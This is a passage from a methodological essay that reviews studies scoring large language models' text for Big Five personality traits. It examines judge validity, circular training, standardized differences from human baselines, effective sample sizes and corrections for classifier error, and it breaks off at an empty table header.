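The check can establish little. If someone shuffled the comments randomly among the celebrities, at least five of the eight pairs would still match, because INFJ is so common in both columns. There would again be seven matches whenever the one INTJ set of posts was paired with the one INTJ set of comments, which happens one time in eight. So the evidence for consistency rests on a single celebrity who was typed INTJ twice. Nobody knows any of the celebrities' real types, and the researchers withheld the names.

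The judge typed the Llama posts as ESTJ, so it doesn't always output INFJ. But the task may have influenced the result. The posts restated news summaries, while the comments reacted to someone's tweet about a hobby or a football game. A factual, impersonal text could easily be typed as sensing and thinking, whoever writes it. The celebrities weren't asked to tweet about those summaries, so their posts don't show how the task affects a person's score.

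The 100 repetitions reduce the chance of error, as Song and colleagues say, but only for errors that differ from one set of tweets to the next. If the judge consistently classifies a news style as a personality, repetition would not help, because the same error would occur each time.

### Machine text varies less

A judge is also useful only if the texts differ in the traits it measures. In *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) ran ready-made judges on human and machine texts in the same genres, including hotel reviews, student essays, news and Reddit posts. The judges estimated 13 characteristics of each text's author, including the Big Five, empathy, age and gender. The estimates varied much less for the machine texts. The researchers say these texts sound as if an "average" human wrote them, though a real person would seldom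 score as average on every characteristic.

The researchers also tried to tell human and machine text apart using only the 13 estimates. A program sorted the texts into two groups without knowing their source, and the researchers labelled the group with less variation as machine text. This worked well for film reviews (F1 score of .81) and English essays (.78). The other results are less impressive than they look, because when half the texts come from machines, labelling every text as machine-written already gives an F1 of .67. Reddit posts scored .65, with every machine text found but half of the "machine" labels wrong, almost the same result as labelling everything machine-written.

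A more basic reason for caution is that thousands of people wrote the human texts, while a single model, GPT-4, wrote all the machine texts in six of the genres. One person's 2,000 reviews would also vary less than reviews by 2,000 people, and psychologists would take that as a sign of a stable personality. The fair comparison would therefore be with many texts by one person. GPT-4 also always chose the most likely next word, which removes variety. The student essays come closer to a fair test because seven models wrote them.

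Whatever its cause, a narrow range makes a judge less useful. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at *r* with some outside standard, such as readers' ratings, when people are the writers. Now the spread of its scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, while its errors stay the same size. The correlation becomes

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

If *r* = .40 and the spread is halved, the correlation falls to .21. It falls because the differences the judge has to detect are now small compared with its errors, which haven't grown. The Big Five judge in this study correlated only .35 to .43 with people's own scores before any narrowing of the spread, and Varadarajan and colleagues warn that it was trained on social media and may not work on reviews or essays.

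A narrow range of scores could also mean that the judge fails to detect real differences between the texts. If models express extraversion in ways that people on Facebook don't, a judge trained on Facebook text would give them all middling scores. The scores alone don't show whether the models write blandly or the judge overlooks the relevant cues.

### When a model rewrites a person's essay

Rewriting studies come closest to measuring transfer directly, because the writer's questionnaire scores are known and only the wording changes. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,348 of the student essays that Pennebaker and King collected. The instructions were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text" or a request for better grammar. The researchers trained judges on original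 essays and applied them to the rewrites.

*Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes an example in which a student who spent the weekend partying feels "a little relieved and tired" after a test. The grammar rewrite changes this to "a mixture of relief and fatigue". The events are the same, but the student now sounds older and more formal.

The average F1 score for personality fell from .658 to .602, where guessing gets .514. The judges therefore kept about three-fifths of their advantage over guessing. The drop looks small because the advantage was small to begin with. *Secret Keepers* found that the drop was seldom statistically detectable for any one combination of judge, model and instruction, and became clear only when many combinations were pooled.

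The judges also rated the writers of rewritten essays higher on openness and agreeableness, and lower on extraversion, on average than the students' real labels indicated. The shift was largest for extraversion, at about half a standard deviation. This matters more for a study of models than the loss of accuracy, because averaging over many continuations reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent shift. If the same shift applies to continuations, a model would look open, agreeable and introverted simply because it writes like a model.

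A single change can cause both kinds of failure, as the use of long words shows. In the original essays, students who used more long words were slightly more open (a correlation of .089). After rewriting, the link was no longer statistically detectable. A plausible explanation is that the models put longer words into everybody's essays, as they did with "fatigue". That would raise every student's openness score and stop long words from distinguishing the open students from the rest.

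Other links remained after rewriting. Neurotic students used more negative emotion words, with a correlation of .190 before and .199 after, and social words still correlated with extraversion. Some of the reported losses are doubtful. Sourati and colleagues list the link between extraversion and pronouns as weakened, but the correlation only fell from .064 to .055, a tiny change that crossed the threshold for statistical significance.

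Researchers can easily repeat this test with their own judge and the model they want to study. It measures only how much the model's wording reduces the judge's accuracy. The events in a rewritten essay, such as the party, still come from a real student, whereas the model generates both the events and the wording of a continuation. A judge that fails on rewritten essays will probably fail on continuations too, but one that passes may still fail on continuations.

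### Did the writer fail, or the judge?

No student wrote the continuations, so some researchers assign the model a personality and check whether the judge can recover it. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, by Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, does this with human readers as well. The researchers assigned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku a level from 1 to 5 on one trait and had them answer questions about preferences and outlook in at most five sentences. Eight people rated 288 of the answers from −2 to +2, with three raters per answer, and could also say that they couldn't distinguish the trait.

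The judge was GPT-4o, given the same instructions as the human raters. It had to list clues in the text and reason from them before giving a score. The table compares its scores with the raters' verdicts. The four categories are low, middle, high and not distinguishable.

| Trait | Raters' agreement (kappa), trait visible or not | Judge's F1, trait visible or not | Judge's F1, four categories | Judge's average error in points |
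|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .67 | .87 | .78 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | .66 | .80 | .75 | 1.05 |
| Extraversion | .62 | .76 | .65 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | .71 | .71 | .67 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | .59 | .63 | .50 | 1.77 |

The researchers then ran the judge on the generated texts. Openness came through well for all four models, but neuroticism did not. Nearly half of the texts meant to show some level of neuroticism had no detectable sign of it, and most of the models seemed calm even when told to be highly neurotic.

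Molchanova and colleagues attribute the poor results on neuroticism to the models that wrote the text, suggesting that models can't show emotion and that developers train assistants to be agreeable and calm. But their judge was also least accurate on neuroticism. Its average error was 1.77, which is very large on a scale where a judge that always answered 0 could never be wrong by more than 2. The judge's results for neuroticism therefore provide almost no evidence about the models.

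The human raters' judgments are better evidence, and the researchers report that the raters didn't find the neuroticism either. The wording of the texts also suggests that the fault lay with the models that wrote them. For high neuroticism, the most common nouns that raters picked out as signs of the trait included "support", "health" and "stress", and the most common verbs included "provide", "promote" and "offer". Those words sound more like a leaflet about stress management than an anxious person's writing, so the models seem to have written about emotional difficulty without sounding as if they had any.

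So the models that wrote the text probably did fail, at least in part. But the claim that models can't show emotion is too strong, because GPT-4o produced different levels of neuroticism fairly successfully in the same experiment. However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and may have recognised its own way of sounding anxious. The questions may also have contributed to the failure. People asked about their preferences have little reason to sound worried, and a question about waiting for medical results would have been a better test. All four models are also old by now, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can express.

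### When the writer and the judge learned from the same data

A judge can also seem more accurate than it is when it was trained on the same texts as the model it scores. To train models to express chosen traits, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each with Big Five scores for its author. They fine-tuned a generator for each trait to complete a post from its first five words. They trained the judge on the same posts, split the same way into training and test data. The judge matched the label on 93.8% of the held-out posts. It found the intended trait level in 80.4% of the generators' posts, but in only 59.2% of those that GPT-4o-mini completed from the same five words.

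The comparison gives the generator an advantage unrelated to personality, because the generator and the judge learned from the same collection of posts. Suppose the posts with high extraversion labels happen to mention football more often. The generator learns to mention football when asked for an extravert, and the judge learns to count football as a sign of extraversion. The generator's posts then score well even if nobody in them is outgoing. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't trained on the posts, writes about a crowded party and scores lower. Testing the judge on held-out posts doesn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same collection and have the same link between football and extraversion labels.

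The figure of 93.8% is suspiciously high. If the researchers split the posts at the median, 93.8% would correspond to a correlation of .98 between the judge's scores and the labels. Even if they tested only posts from the top and bottom thirds, the correlation would have to be close to .9. The Facebook judge that Varadarajan and colleagues used reached .35 to .43, and people's questionnaire answers aren't reliable enough for any judge to reach .98.

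The source of the labels probably explains this. Li and colleagues took the posts from the work behind *PsychAdapter* (2024), a method for making a model write with chosen traits. *PsychAdapter*'s description of the training data refers to a language-based assessment that estimates Big Five scores from a text. If the labels in BIG5-CHAT came from that assessment, then the judge learned to reproduce another program's estimates, and 93.8% measures how well it does so. Li and colleagues reached only 50 to 60% accuracy on the student essays, whose labels come from questionnaires, even when they trained a new judge on the essays alone. They concluded that the essays don't suit this kind of classifier. It seems at least as likely that self-reports are much harder to predict than another program's output.

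As an independent check, two graduate students compared pairs of posts without knowing which system had written which. They preferred the generator's expression of the trait to GPT-4o-mini's completion in 79% of cases, so the generator's advantage wasn't just an artefact of shared data. But the students disagreed with the judge about another method, in which a model wrote a new post on a given topic. The judge scored that method at 78.5% with GPT-4o-mini, almost level with the generator, while the students preferred the generator in 66.5% of pairs and the other method in only 14%.

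*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is even more clearly circular. The paper tries to make a model sound extraverted, agreeable or neurotic when it gives opinions on topics such as Coldplay. GPT-4 wrote sample opinions for each trait. The researchers checked the samples for 200 topics by hand and trained a classifier on them. They used this classifier to filter GPT-4's remaining samples for the benchmark, and then to score the edited models. A model therefore succeeds when its opinions resemble those GPT-4 wrote for the target trait. With examples in its prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded 72% of the time.

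The classifier also labelled the unedited models mostly extraverted and neurotic. Molchanova and colleagues found the opposite for neuroticism. The design may explain the difference, because the classifier could only answer extraverted, agreeable or neurotic, with no option for "none of these". Even a lukewarm opinion of Coldplay had to get one of the three labels, and GPT-4's neurotic samples included mild disappointment, such as a remark that beautiful places don't always bring happiness.

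The result can depend on the choice of judge. Mao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well each opinion fitted a list of adjectives. When they edited the older model GPT-J with a written instruction, the classifier's probabilities moved towards the target personality, but GPT-4's ratings moved away from it. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark and again scores the edited responses with a classifier fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data.

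Circular scoring can show that a model has learned the patterns in its training data, which is useful when developing a training method, but it can't show that those patterns express the trait.

### Five tests, in order

A researcher can first have people continue the same openings, with the same instructions and length limit as the model, and fill in a personality questionnaire. This checks the judge on the kind of text the study will use. If its scores don't track the questionnaires, there is no reason to use it on the model's text. The test also shows how the task itself affects the scores. If Song and colleagues had asked fifty people to tweet about those news summaries, and most had come out as ESTJ, the task would be enough to explain the Llama result. But if people and models score differently, this test can't show whether the difference comes from the trait or from how the judge handles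 machine-written text.

Blind human ratings can test whether the judge works on text written by a model. The researcher mixes the people's texts with the model's and has at least three readers rate each one, without revealing who wrote it or any assigned personality. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the judge's and the readers' ratings separately for human and machine text. If it is .50 for people and .30 for the model, the judge is much worse at detecting what readers see in the model's text. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% power takes about 275 texts of each kind, so a few dozen per trait isn't enough. Readers may recognise machine text anyway, so it helps to ask them at the end who they think wrote each text and check whether their guesses influenced their ratings.

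Agreement with human readers shows that the judge captures the impression a text makes. It doesn't show that the text reflects the model's personality, because both readers and the judge can mistake trained politeness for agreeableness. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs a task such as a negotiation, in which the model can be courteous without conceding anything.

Assigning high and low levels of each trait gives the researcher a known direction to look for. The model continues the same openings with each assignment, and the judge's scores should rise and fall accordingly. All five traits need scoring every time, in case they move together, as they seemed to in Karra and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. The blind readers should rate these texts too, because the result is hard to interpret without them:

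| | Readers notice the assigned trait | Readers don't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge detects it** | The judge works on obvious cases | The judge may be using words copied from the instruction |
| **Judge misses it** | The judge failed | The model probably failed to express it |

Copied words are a risk, since about 16% of the language patterns Molchanova and colleagues found in their texts came from the prompts. A researcher can delete the copied words and score the texts again.

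A judge can pass this test without being able to detect the small differences between two models given no personality instructions. A model told to be extremely extraverted usually exaggerates the trait, which makes it easy to recognise. Milder assignments make the test harder, but readers also need to check the resulting text, because the models in that experiment often expressed a high or low level of a trait when assigned a middle one.

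A second judge, trained on different data, guards against errors specific to one dataset. Two classifiers trained on the same student essays aren't independent, and neither are two judges that both learned from text by GPT-4. A better pair would be a classifier trained on essays with questionnaire labels and a general language model from a different company than the model under study. If the judges disagree about which of two models is more extraverted, the study has no result for extraversion yet. Agreement is more encouraging, but both judges learned from human writing, at least indirectly, so both could make the same mistake about politeness.

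Finally, the researcher should control for length by cutting every text to the same number of sentences, and for topic by comparing only texts about the same thing, such as stories about parties. If the difference between two models disappears when the topics match, the judge was responding to topic. Song and colleagues could have asked for a post and a comment about the same event, which would have separated the effect of role from the effect of topic.

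Matching topics can remove evidence of a trait, because the choice of topic may itself reflect that trait. It therefore helps to report scores both with and without matching. A difference that appears only without matching could be a tendency to pick certain topics, which a researcher can measure by counting topics, without a personality judge.

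## Turning scores into a profile and comparing it with people

A raw score depends on how the judge was trained as well as on the text, so you need a human baseline to tell whether it is high. Suppose a judge gives a model's texts an average agreeableness score of 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives texts that people wrote from the same openings an average of 0.309. The model comes across as much more agreeable than people do, even though its score is below the middle of the scale.

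Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, collected questions from 175 Reddit forums, on subjects from homeschooling to microbial life on other planets, along with people's replies of 100 to 300 words. They had six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, reply to a subset of these questions. The analysis used 11,678 human comments. They aimed for about 10,000 replies from each model, but the actual number ranged from 7,183 to 16,350.

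The judge was a set of five classifiers that Shem-Tov and Rabinovich had trained on exaggerated passages written by GPT-3.5. The classifiers were applied to Reddit text only after training, although Sotto Porat and Rabinovich describe the training data as Reddit discussions. Each score is the estimated probability that a text is high on a given trait. People average only 0.309 on agreeableness, probably because few ordinary comments are as gushing as the high-agreeableness training passages.

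### Standardized differences

Raw differences are hard to compare across traits, because scores for some traits vary more than others. A standardized difference (Cohen's *d*) divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

*d* = (model average − human average) / √((*s*ₘ² + *s*ₕ²)/2),

where *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of the model's and the people's scores. For Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness, this is (0.416 − 0.309) / 0.077 = 1.39. The table applies the formula to the published averages at temperature 0. The results at 0.7 are almost the same.

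| Writer | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, raw average | 0.491 | 0.425 | 0.309 | 0.512 | 0.315 |
| People, standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.01 | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.07 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | +0.29 | +0.63 | −0.22 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.12 | +0.43 | +0.93 | −0.33 | +0.77 |
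| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.06 | +0.69 | +1.23 | −0.39 | +0.91 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.02 | +0.73 | +1.16 | −0.79 | +0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | +0.77 | +1.39 | −0.74 | +1.21 |

By the usual convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama comment scores higher for agreeableness than a randomly chosen human comment 84% of the time. For Claude, whose raw average is 0.330, this happens 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

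Sotto Porat and Rabinovich write that all the models score lower than people on neuroticism, but Claude's average in the table is 0.518, slightly above the human average of 0.512. The difference is tiny but statistically significant, as is nearly every difference in the study. With thousands of texts per writer, a test can detect differences too small to matter.

They also describe openness as generally comparable between models and people. In raw points, Llama's openness is 0.051 above the human average and its neuroticism is 0.062 below. But openness scores vary less, so the two gaps are about equally large in standard deviations. If the neuroticism gap counts as a clear difference from people, the openness gap does too.

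The results for the four traits other than extraversion look suspiciously similar. Claude is closest to people on all of them, followed by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and the three open models are furthest away. Assistant training might make a model kinder, calmer and more organised all at once. But Karra and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 also moved up or down on all traits together, and a judge that responded to something broad, such as friendly and polished wording, would produce the same pattern.

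Wording alone could explain the smaller gaps. When Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite student essays under neutral instructions, the judges' scores shifted by up to about half a standard deviation. Claude's agreeableness gap of 0.31 is within that range, while Llama's 1.39 is far outside it. The comparison is rough because the judges and texts were different. A researcher could have each model rewrite the human comments and use the rewrites as a second baseline.

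The choice of standard deviation also affects the result. Dividing by the human standard deviation alone gives 0.32 for Claude and 1.62 for Llama. This is better for comparing several models because the unit is the same for all of them.

In either case, the unit is the standard deviation of single human comments. People's averages over many comments vary much less than single comments do. Suppose a fifth of the variance between human comments comes from who wrote them. The standard deviation of people's long-run averages is then √0.2, or 0.45, times that of single comments, and Llama's lead of 1.62 becomes 3.6 when measured in that smaller unit. This study therefore supports the claim "more agreeable than 95% of human comments", but not "more agreeable than 95% of people".

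### A simulated crowd

The researchers prompted each model to "Behave like several social media users" and write as many comments on each post as they had collected from people. The prompt specified that the comments should differ "like if written by different people". The model wrote all of its comments for a post in one go, so the averages describe a group of users that it made up.

One post came from somebody with chronic post-traumatic stress who kept forgetting things. Claude replied as a fellow sufferer who had feared losing their mind, and the judge scored the reply 0.714 for neuroticism. Llama's reply, which invented a car accident, scored 0.650. A real user's reply, from a busy parent with ADHD, scored 0.677. Claude's score is a reasonable measure of how it imagines a Reddit user with trauma, but a poor measure of how it would answer the post's author as an assistant, since an assistant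 would more likely offer sympathy and advice than describe symptoms of its own. Writing as a Reddit user may be why Claude's neuroticism isn't below the human average.

The prompt probably also affected the spread of the scores. The models' scores mostly varied slightly more than people's, whereas Varadarajan and colleagues found much less variation in machine text. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich suggest that the models learned from a wider range of personalities than Reddit contains. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for diversity, which would also explain why raising the temperature made so little difference.

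The paper acknowledges that the prompt may have biased the models' style. To measure the effect, a researcher could ask for one reply per call, without mentioning social media users, and compare the results with those from the original prompt. The new results would describe the model's usual manner, whereas the original ones describe how the model imagines the public.

People chose which posts to answer, while the models had to answer whatever they received. Those who answer a post about memory loss, for example, often have memory problems themselves. The study also left out everyone who wrote fewer than 100 words, which excludes most Reddit commenters. The human baseline is therefore people who write long Reddit comments on subjects they care about, and their ages, countries and genders are unknown.

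Comments also differed in length. Human comments averaged 156 words and most models averaged between 125 and 165, but Mixtral averaged only 76. Its comments fell below the minimum length so often that the researchers lowered it to 50 words for that model. They saw no clear bias from this, but they don't report a comparison at equal length.

### What the subreddit check can establish

To check the judge, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich listed the forums with the highest and lowest average scores for each trait. The lists are plausible. People's neuroticism scores were highest in forums about obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress, bipolar disorder, ADHD and new parenthood. Extraversion was low in forums about books, poetry, journaling and meditation. Claude's least neurotic comments were about simple living, homeschooling and backpacking.

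So the scores respond to content in a sensible direction, but the check can't separate personality from topic. A calm nurse who gives advice in a trauma forum will write about panic and nightmares, and a judge that only counted such words would produce the same list.

It also can't support the comparison between models and people, because the researchers ranked the forums separately for each writer. If the judge added 0.1 to the agreeableness of every Llama comment because of its polished wording, Llama's forums would stay in the same order. The study's main finding is a gap of this kind, so only a test on both human and model text, such as blind human ratings, could rule out the error.

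The researchers left conscientiousness out of the check and did not interpret its scores. They argue that the trait consists largely of internal qualities, such as self-discipline and reliability, which don't consistently show in word choice. That is sensible, but it also casts doubt on the scores for other traits. Llama's gap on conscientiousness is 1.21 standard deviations, the second largest of its five. If text barely reveals the trait, most of that gap must come from something else, which may also be raising the agreeableness and openness scores.

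### How many observations there really are

Texts that continue the same opening tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a text from a new opening would. With *N* texts in total, *m* texts per opening and a correlation *ρ* between the scores of texts from the same opening, the effective sample size is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The correlation *ρ* is the share of the variance that comes from the openings. Karra and colleagues used 50 openings with 30 samples each. If *ρ* is 0.3, those 1,500 texts are equivalent to 1,500 / 9.7, or about 155 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of samples from the same 50 openings would be equivalent to only 50 / 0.3, or about 167. Spreading the 1,500 texts over 300 openings would make them equivalent to about 682.

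Treating all 1,500 texts as independent can change a conclusion. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, it gives a 95% interval of ±0.004 around the average, when the correct interval is ±0.013. A gap of 0.006, like Claude's on neuroticism, is outside the first interval but well within the second, so it could easily be chance, even before allowing for uncertainty in the human average.

The mistake is common in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. When a model answers each question several times, he recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages. For continuations, this means averaging the scores for each opening. Miller also warns that lowering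 the temperature to make results less noisy can increase the differences between questions.

Human texts need the same care. Several comments by one person aren't independent, and neither are comments by different people on the same post.

Using the same openings for the model and for people has a further advantage, because the researcher can subtract one average from the other within each opening. An opening about a funeral lowers everybody's extraversion, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. If *SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of the two overall averages, and *r* is the correlation between the model's and the people's averages across openings, the standard error of the difference is

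√(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2*r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂).

If both standard errors are 0.10 and the correlation is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.089, compared with 0.141 for two unrelated sets of openings. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do both the grouping and the pairing.

### When the judge miscounts

Some studies report a share instead of an average, such as "60% of the model's texts are high in agreeableness". The share depends heavily on the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of Llama's comments would count as highly agreeable at a cutoff of 0.5, compared with well under 1% of people's comments.

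Even with a sensible cutoff, the judge's mistakes distort the share, and they don't cancel out. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly high texts that the judge calls high, and specificity is the proportion of truly low texts that it calls low. If *π* is the true share of high texts, the judge will call this share high:

*p* = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*).

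Solving for *π* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

*π* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge labels 60% of a model's texts high in agreeableness. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65, the true share is 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%. If its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity 0.55, the true share is 0.15 / 0.30, or 50%. Both judges are right 65% of the time on a balanced set of texts, so a published accuracy of 65% isn't enough to determine which share is correct.

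The denominator is a bigger problem, because dividing by 0.30 multiplies any error in the observed share by more than three. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the first judge scored the equivalent of 155 independent texts, and the researcher measured its error rates on 100 high and 100 low texts. The estimated true share of 83% then has a 95% interval from about 47% to 100%, so a judge this weak can't give a useful share for one model.

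When the openings are independent but the texts are not, resampling is easier than using a formula. The researcher draws the openings again at random with replacement, draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty, applies the correction, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this procedure, resampling papers instead of openings, to estimate how often reviews of the same scientific paper made similar points.

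This assumes that the error rates apply to the texts being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the checked texts contain a different share of high cases, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on both sets. Error rates measured on human writing may well not hold for a chat model. If the model's routine politeness makes the judge label more of its low-agreeableness texts as agreeable, specificity falls, and a correction based on human texts will leave the estimated share of agreeable texts too high.

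*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison less accurate. The judges in the study marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

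The error rates must therefore come from the studied model's own texts, with careful readers deciding which texts are high in the trait. Readers' agreement with Shem-Tov and Rabinovich's classifiers can't provide these rates, because it was measured on human comments and combines both kinds of mistake.

Once readers have labelled some of the model's texts, there is a safer method than the correction above. It starts from the readers' share and uses the judge only to adjust it:

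estimate = readers' share + *λ* × (judge's share on all texts − judge's share on the labelled texts).

The weight *λ* is small when the judge is poor, and near zero when the judge is useless, which leaves the readers' own figure. Suppose readers call 40 of 100 texts high, while the judge calls 55 of the same 100 high and 60% of all texts high. If *λ* is 0.3, the estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (60 − 55) = 41.5%. Fiedler found this method the most dependable of those tested, although in the biology example it put Gemma about 14 points ahead, which was the right direction but far too large a gap.

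### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a profile or repeat the study:

- The distribution of scores for each trait, for both the model and people. An average of 0.4 can come from uniformly mild texts or from a mixture of extremes, and a histogram shows which.
- The standardized difference from people, with a 95% interval that treats openings as the independent units. The study should state the number of openings as well as texts, and which standard deviation it divided by.
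- Who the people were, how many took part, how the researchers recruited them, and how their task differed from the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for these details, and for an explanation if there is no human baseline.
- The judge's exact version, its prompt or training data, and how well it agreed with readers on human text and on this model's text. A study that reports shares should add the cutoff, the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and whether it corrected the shares.
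- Every opening, with the model's and the people's average for each. If three openings out of fifty produce most of a difference, this is where it will show.
- The model version, full prompt and sampling settings, the number of texts per call, and how many texts the researchers discarded and why.

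## Comparing judge and questionnaire when the model is assigned a personality

Researchers can also compare a judge's scores with the model's own questionnaire answers. A correlation needs many pairs of scores, but one model supplies only one pair per trait, so researchers usually assign the model many personalities. They give it an instruction such as "I'm extremely talkative" and have it fill in a questionnaire. They then give it the same instruction before a writing task, and a judge scores the text. Another instruction, such as "I'm a bit silent", gives a second pair of scores. After hundreds of instructions, researchers can calculate how closely the two scores rise and fall together.

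The correlations between judge and questionnaire scores can be much higher than those for people. But the model writes the text and answers the questionnaire under an instruction that names the trait, so what the agreement shows is disputed.

### Status updates from 2,250 profiles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran a very large study of this kind, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

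The instructions used 104 adjectives in pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion. Words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turned each pair into nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". Each profile used a list of adjectives to set one trait to one level and added one of 50 short biographies, such as "I like to garden. I like photography." Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies make 2,250 profiles.

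For every profile, the model rated the 300 statements of a Big Five questionnaire from 1 to 5. With Google's PaLM models, the researchers could see how probable each possible continuation of a prompt was. They put the statement and the rating scale in the prompt and took the number most likely to come next as the answer. For the other models, they used software that blocks all output except the five options.

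This method gives the same answer every time and makes refusal impossible. Each statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. However, the forced number doesn't show that a model might refuse to answer or qualify its answer in an ordinary chat.

For the writing task, the researchers replaced the questionnaire with a request for Facebook status updates about work, family, romantic life and other topics. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o each had to write 20 updates at a time, 25 times per profile, for a target of 1.125 million updates per model. The target for Flan-PaLM 540B was 225,000.

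The judge was Apply Magic Sauce, a research service that estimates personality from text. Its developers trained it on people's social media updates, the same genre the models were asked to write. That training data had never been public, so the models were unlikely to have learned from the same posts. But the judge learned from human authors, so its accuracy may still not carry over to text written by models. Serapio-García and colleagues supported its scores with word clouds, which are a weaker check than blind human ratings.

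Questionnaire and judge scores correlated at .67 on average across the four models and five traits, compared with .38 for people in earlier research. The first version of *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* included writing from only one model, Flan-PaLM 540B, for which the average correlation was .55.

The table shows how closely each score followed the assigned level. Each cell gives two rank correlations with that level, first for the questionnaire score and then for the judge's score.

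| Assigned trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .97 / .76 | .95 / .85 | .94 / .84 | .98 / .83 |
| Agreeableness | .94 / .77 | .93 / .79 | .88 / .84 | .96 / .89 |
| Conscientiousness | .97 / .68 | .96 / .72 | .91 / .77 | .97 / .81 |
| Neuroticism | .96 / .72 | .95 / .77 | .87 / .77 | .97 / .74 |
| Openness | .96 / .47 | .95 / .76 | .91 / .84 | .97 / .82 |

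The questionnaire scores followed the instructions almost perfectly. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, nearly the full range of the scale. The judge's scores followed the instructions less closely, and by far the least closely for openness in Flan-PaLM's updates.

The comparison with people is misleading. The model's assigned profiles run from one extreme to the other, which raises a correlation by itself. The people in the earlier research filled in a questionnaire and wrote their posts without being told to be "extremely talkative", so they differed only as much as people ordinarily do. A fairer comparison would give human volunteers the same 2,250 profiles and ask them to play the parts in both tasks, and their correlation might well exceed .67.

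The writing task also assigned only one trait at a time, which is easier than assigning all five. In a separate questionnaire experiment, the researchers set all five traits to extremely high or extremely low at once. Averaged over the traits, the gap between GPT-4o's median scores for the two extremes was 2.5 points, down from 3.5 when traits were assigned singly. Real characters have all five traits, so agreement for a complete personality may be lower.

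### Stories with human readers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*PersonaLLM*, 2023) assigned all five traits together. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play characters, each with one of the 32 possible trait combinations, such as introverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. There were ten characters per combination, so each model played 320. Every character filled in a 44-statement questionnaire and wrote an 800-word personal story, with instructions not to mention its traits. People then read the stories.

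A word search still found trait words in 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose 32 GPT-4 stories without such words, one for each combination, for the human ratings. Five people rated each story's author from 1 to 5 on every trait. Some raters knew that an AI had written the stories, and others did not.

In the table, *d* is the gap, in standard deviations, between the questionnaire scores of characters assigned the high end of a trait and those assigned the low end. The accuracy columns show how often the majority of readers recognised the assigned end in GPT-4's stories. The last two columns give the correlation between readers' ratings and the characters' questionnaire scores.

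| Trait | *d*, GPT-3.5 | *d*, GPT-4 | Accuracy, unaware of AI | Accuracy, aware of AI | Correlation, unaware | Correlation, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
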